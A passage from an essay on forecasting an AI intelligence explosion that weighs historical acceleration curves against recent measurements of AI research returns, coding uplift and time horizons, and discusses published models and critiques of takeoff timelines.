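| Brains, by volume | 16 | 150-fold | About AD 9600 | 6 years |
| Brains, by diameter | 5.3 | 455-fold | First century AD | 2 years |
| What happened | 7 | 60-fold | About 1750 | 15 years |

Every forecast is poor. The forecast based on the hunting era misses the date by about 1,500 years. The one based on brain volume is closer on the doubling time but misses the date by almost 8,000 years. Measuring the same brains by diameter instead moves the predicted date by more than 9,000 years. One case is too few to prove that biological history is useless as a guide. But a forecaster would have needed to know in advance whether to measure volume or diameter, and the theory of economic growth gives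 no basis for choosing.

Chaisson's figures for energy use per person avoid this difficulty because they measure the same quantity in the same unit, from early relatives of humans to modern societies. They are probably the best way to connect the two records, but they begin only three million years ago.

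## How much does a historical prior count beside measurements of AI?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a period of much faster growth beginning this century, before looking at any list of milestones. The table shows how three likelihood ratios for the acceleration sequence would change that estimate. The last column does the same for someone who is almost certain that growth will stay steady and starts at 0.1%. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

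| Likelihood ratio | Who might defend it | Starting from 10% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sceptic who thinks selective historians would write the same list either way | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | Someone who, like Hanson, takes a weak hint from past speed-ups | 14% | 0.15% |
| 3 | Someone who thinks the fitted hyperbola describes a real process that is still under way | 25% | 0.3% |

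Modis, who sees signs of a slowdown, might choose a ratio below 1. At 0.5, the 10% falls to about 5%.

Even a likelihood ratio of 3 is far too small for the sequence to justify confidence in a takeoff. Going from 10% to 95% would take a ratio of 171. The list of milestones seems unlikely to justify a ratio that large, because a world that sped up until now and then levelled off would have produced the same milestones.

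The sequence makes the largest proportional difference to the forecaster who starts at 0.1%, because it can triple their estimate to 0.3%. They would still be almost certain of steady growth, and would need a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach the 10% at which the other forecaster began.

These calculations treat the sequence of past accelerations as separate from the forecaster's other evidence, which may not be right once there are measurements of AI. Someone deciding whether to walk on a frozen pond might infer from a cold winter that the ice is probably thick. If they then drill a hole and find 20 centimetres of ice, the cold winter adds nothing, because it mattered only as a clue to the thickness. Past accelerations are a similar clue to whether AI could improve its own development strongly enough to speed up growth. If researchers could measure that feedback well, past accelerations would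 add little to the forecast.

### What current forecasts start from

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group's current model first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 the group estimated its arrival date in three ways.

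The forecasters' favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2 today and thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. So the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The starting uplift is very uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks understated the effect. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and they may have overstated it. If we keep Kokotajlo's other two figures, the wait is about 44 months with an uplift of 1.04 and about 13 months with an uplift of 4.

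The second method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. The third uses METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans.

All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. None of the three methods uses long-run history, and even METR's series goes back only to 2019.

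AI Futures Project's dates have moved a good deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list a further update from November 2026, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

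In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in ten years. The paper uses history as a unit of measurement, with a century of progress meaning what the world would achieve by 2125 at the pace of the last hundred years. But its argument relies on a recent trend in AI, where the cognitive labour available from models grows more than twentyfold a year.

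### Returns to research effort

In forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, AI improves the software of its successors so quickly that years of progress take months. The most important number in these forecasts is the return to research effort, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If quality doubles one and a half times, for example, r is 1.5.

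Suppose that AI systems do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort therefore doubles, which brings r further doublings of software quality. When r is above 1, each round achieves more than the last and progress speeds up. When r is below 1, each round achieves less and progress slows. The usual equation is:

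dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, with r = λ/β

Here A is software quality and E is research effort. β measures how much harder improvements get to find as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If E is proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β).

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what this could mean for the pace of progress. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

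The last row of this table gives their result. The other rows keep λ the same and raise β. In every row the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% longer | Nearly 11 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months |

By the end of those 17 months, progress would be over ten times as fast as today. But Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include every value of r in the table, so we can't yet tell from the measurements whether the wait would be 17 months or 11 years.

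The last row is also hyperbolic growth, the same kind of curve Korotayev fitted to the milestones. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take about 19 months, and software quality would then be infinite. Chan and colleagues don't expect this, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They count time from when AI has fully automated the research, so the calculation gives a speed rather than a calendar date. Its inputs, unlike Korotayev's, describe the process that is supposed to accelerate.

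Those inputs could still be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting published researchers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Their data come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to research may be due to bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Experiments may be a more serious obstacle. If they need proportionally more computing power as AI models grow, software improvements alone might not be enough for an explosion.

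Chan and colleagues use history mostly to give a sense of scale. They note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years. They also cite research on crops, drugs and computer hardware, where each further advance has taken more effort. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it covers decades of research rather than billions of years of evolution.

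### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't wait for full automation. They ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model this happens if:

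return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

They set the first term at 1, because they estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort behind it have both been tripling each year. They set the third at 6.5, because the ECI rises by about that much whenever efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that an AI model that scores one point higher on the ECI must make research at least 15% more productive.

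They then compare this threshold with the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If we accept the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026, productivity rose by about 9% per point, since sixteen 9% increases compound to a fourfold rise. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold uplift.

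The conclusion that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining depends on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But if the uplift was 2, as Kokotajlo thinks, productivity rose by only about 4% per point, and the feedback would be too weak under either efficiency estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

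Two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They write that the least certain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI models become more capable. Long-run history doesn't help estimate this. The paper compares the possible consequences with the Enlightenment and cites Hanson's 2008 article, but its numbers don't depend on either.

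The measured trends mostly point toward stronger feedback. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. METR's time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued, AI systems could complete projects that take people several months by mid-2028.

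These gains may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, early gains could come quickly and then run out.

The speed of progress alone is also a poor measure of the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle. This can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without it, for example because companies are spending more. A list of milestones has the same limitation, because it records at best how fast things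 changed.

The time each improvement cycle takes also matters. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth toward infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. A large training run can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed one, the rounds couldn't keep getting closer together, however much each one achieved. The AI Futures Project has added training time to its model for a similar reason, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

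### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion without relying on any view about the milestone lists. He argues against the very strong claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible, and he doesn't think its defenders have provided it. He uses the past mainly as a warning, citing, for example, von Foerster's prediction that the population would become infinite in 2026.

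One of his arguments is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a process. If AI instantly completed the steps that take nine-tenths of the time, the remaining steps would still take as long as before, so the process would run only ten times as fast. Another is that performance tends to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction.

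Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He expects ideas in AI research to become harder to find too, whether people or machines do the work, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

But falling productivity doesn't rule out an explosion, as his example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold. That is about four doublings of effort for more than 21 doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. (The effort included equipment as well as researchers, so the return to labour alone was lower.) Progress didn't explode, because better chips couldn't do most of the research on the next ones.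 For AI, the question is whether better software can do most of the research needed to improve it further.

Thorstad's point about how long fast growth can last is harder to answer. Ho and Whitfill's estimates come from a young field, and returns could fall long before machines are orders of magnitude ahead of people. Nine doublings would make software 512 times better, and nobody has data on returns at that level. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His argument is therefore compatible with a short burst of very fast progress, which could be enough for some kinds of takeoff.

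The acceleration sequence wouldn't make the claim much more plausible to begin with. Thorstad gives no figure, but if he started at a probability of 0.1%, the most generous ratio in the first table would raise it only to 0.3%.

### A direct model with the same fault as the milestone curves

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the calculations behind that scenario in 2025. In one version, the forecasters assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, so all the doublings together take:

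4.5 months / 0.10 = 45 months

The time horizon then becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still put the most likely arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2026 and the median in 2035.

The 10% figure strongly affected the result, but the forecasters allowed for no uncertainty in it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 7.5 years. If each took 20% less, this would happen in less than two years.

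The forecasters did have reasons to expect later doublings to be easier. For instance, they suggested that moving from week-long to year-long tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubts this, because an amateur can often do a week's work by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs real experience. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also pointed to a recent speed-up in the trend, but many other curves would fit it equally well.

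This is much the same weakness we saw in the milestone curves. The date depends on how quickly the intervals shrink, and there are very few data points for estimating that. Even when a model uses measurements of AI, its date can come mostly from an assumption about the shape of the curve.

However, new measurements of AI arrive every few months, unlike new evolutionary transitions, so forecasters can correct such a model much sooner. They have since added uncertainty to the 10% figure, and they now write that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses" and give more weight to coding uplift. They also compared *AI 2027* with events through mid-2026 and found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. Some of those comparisons use their own estimates of uplift, so this isn't a fully independent test.

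### Do weak models leave room for history?

Measurements of AI are still poor enough that a sensible forecaster should use other evidence too, but that evidence has to bear on what the measurements leave uncertain. Someone who can't reliably measure the thickness of a lake's ice would check last month's temperatures, because the dates of the ice ages would reveal almost nothing about it. The history of cosmic and evolutionary acceleration likewise does little to resolve what measurements of AI leave uncertain.

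The main uncertainties in these models include how quickly AI research gets harder, how much computing power experiments need, and which tasks resist automation. Past research on chips, drugs and crops helps with the first of these, but knowing when multicellular life appeared doesn't help with any of them.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters already use a much shorter history to adjust for what their model leaves out. Eli Lifland moves his dates later partly because he now thinks his own earlier guess of 2030 for a superhuman coder looks better than the December 2028 date from an earlier model. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowers the current model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for problems nobody has thought of. The record of similar forecasts is a better guide to the size of such corrections than the spacing of evolutionary transitions.

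The pre-human milestones also have little effect when the other evidence is inconclusive. At the ratio of 1.1 suggested earlier, they would raise a 40% estimate only to 42%. By comparison, switching from one published estimate of algorithmic progress to another halved Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

History is more useful if takeoff means faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. They found little direct evidence of how much output rises as AI becomes more capable. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Measurements inside AI companies can't show how quickly other firms will change. The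 spread of farming and industry gives some evidence of how long a whole economy takes to move to a faster rate of growth, though the technologies were very different.
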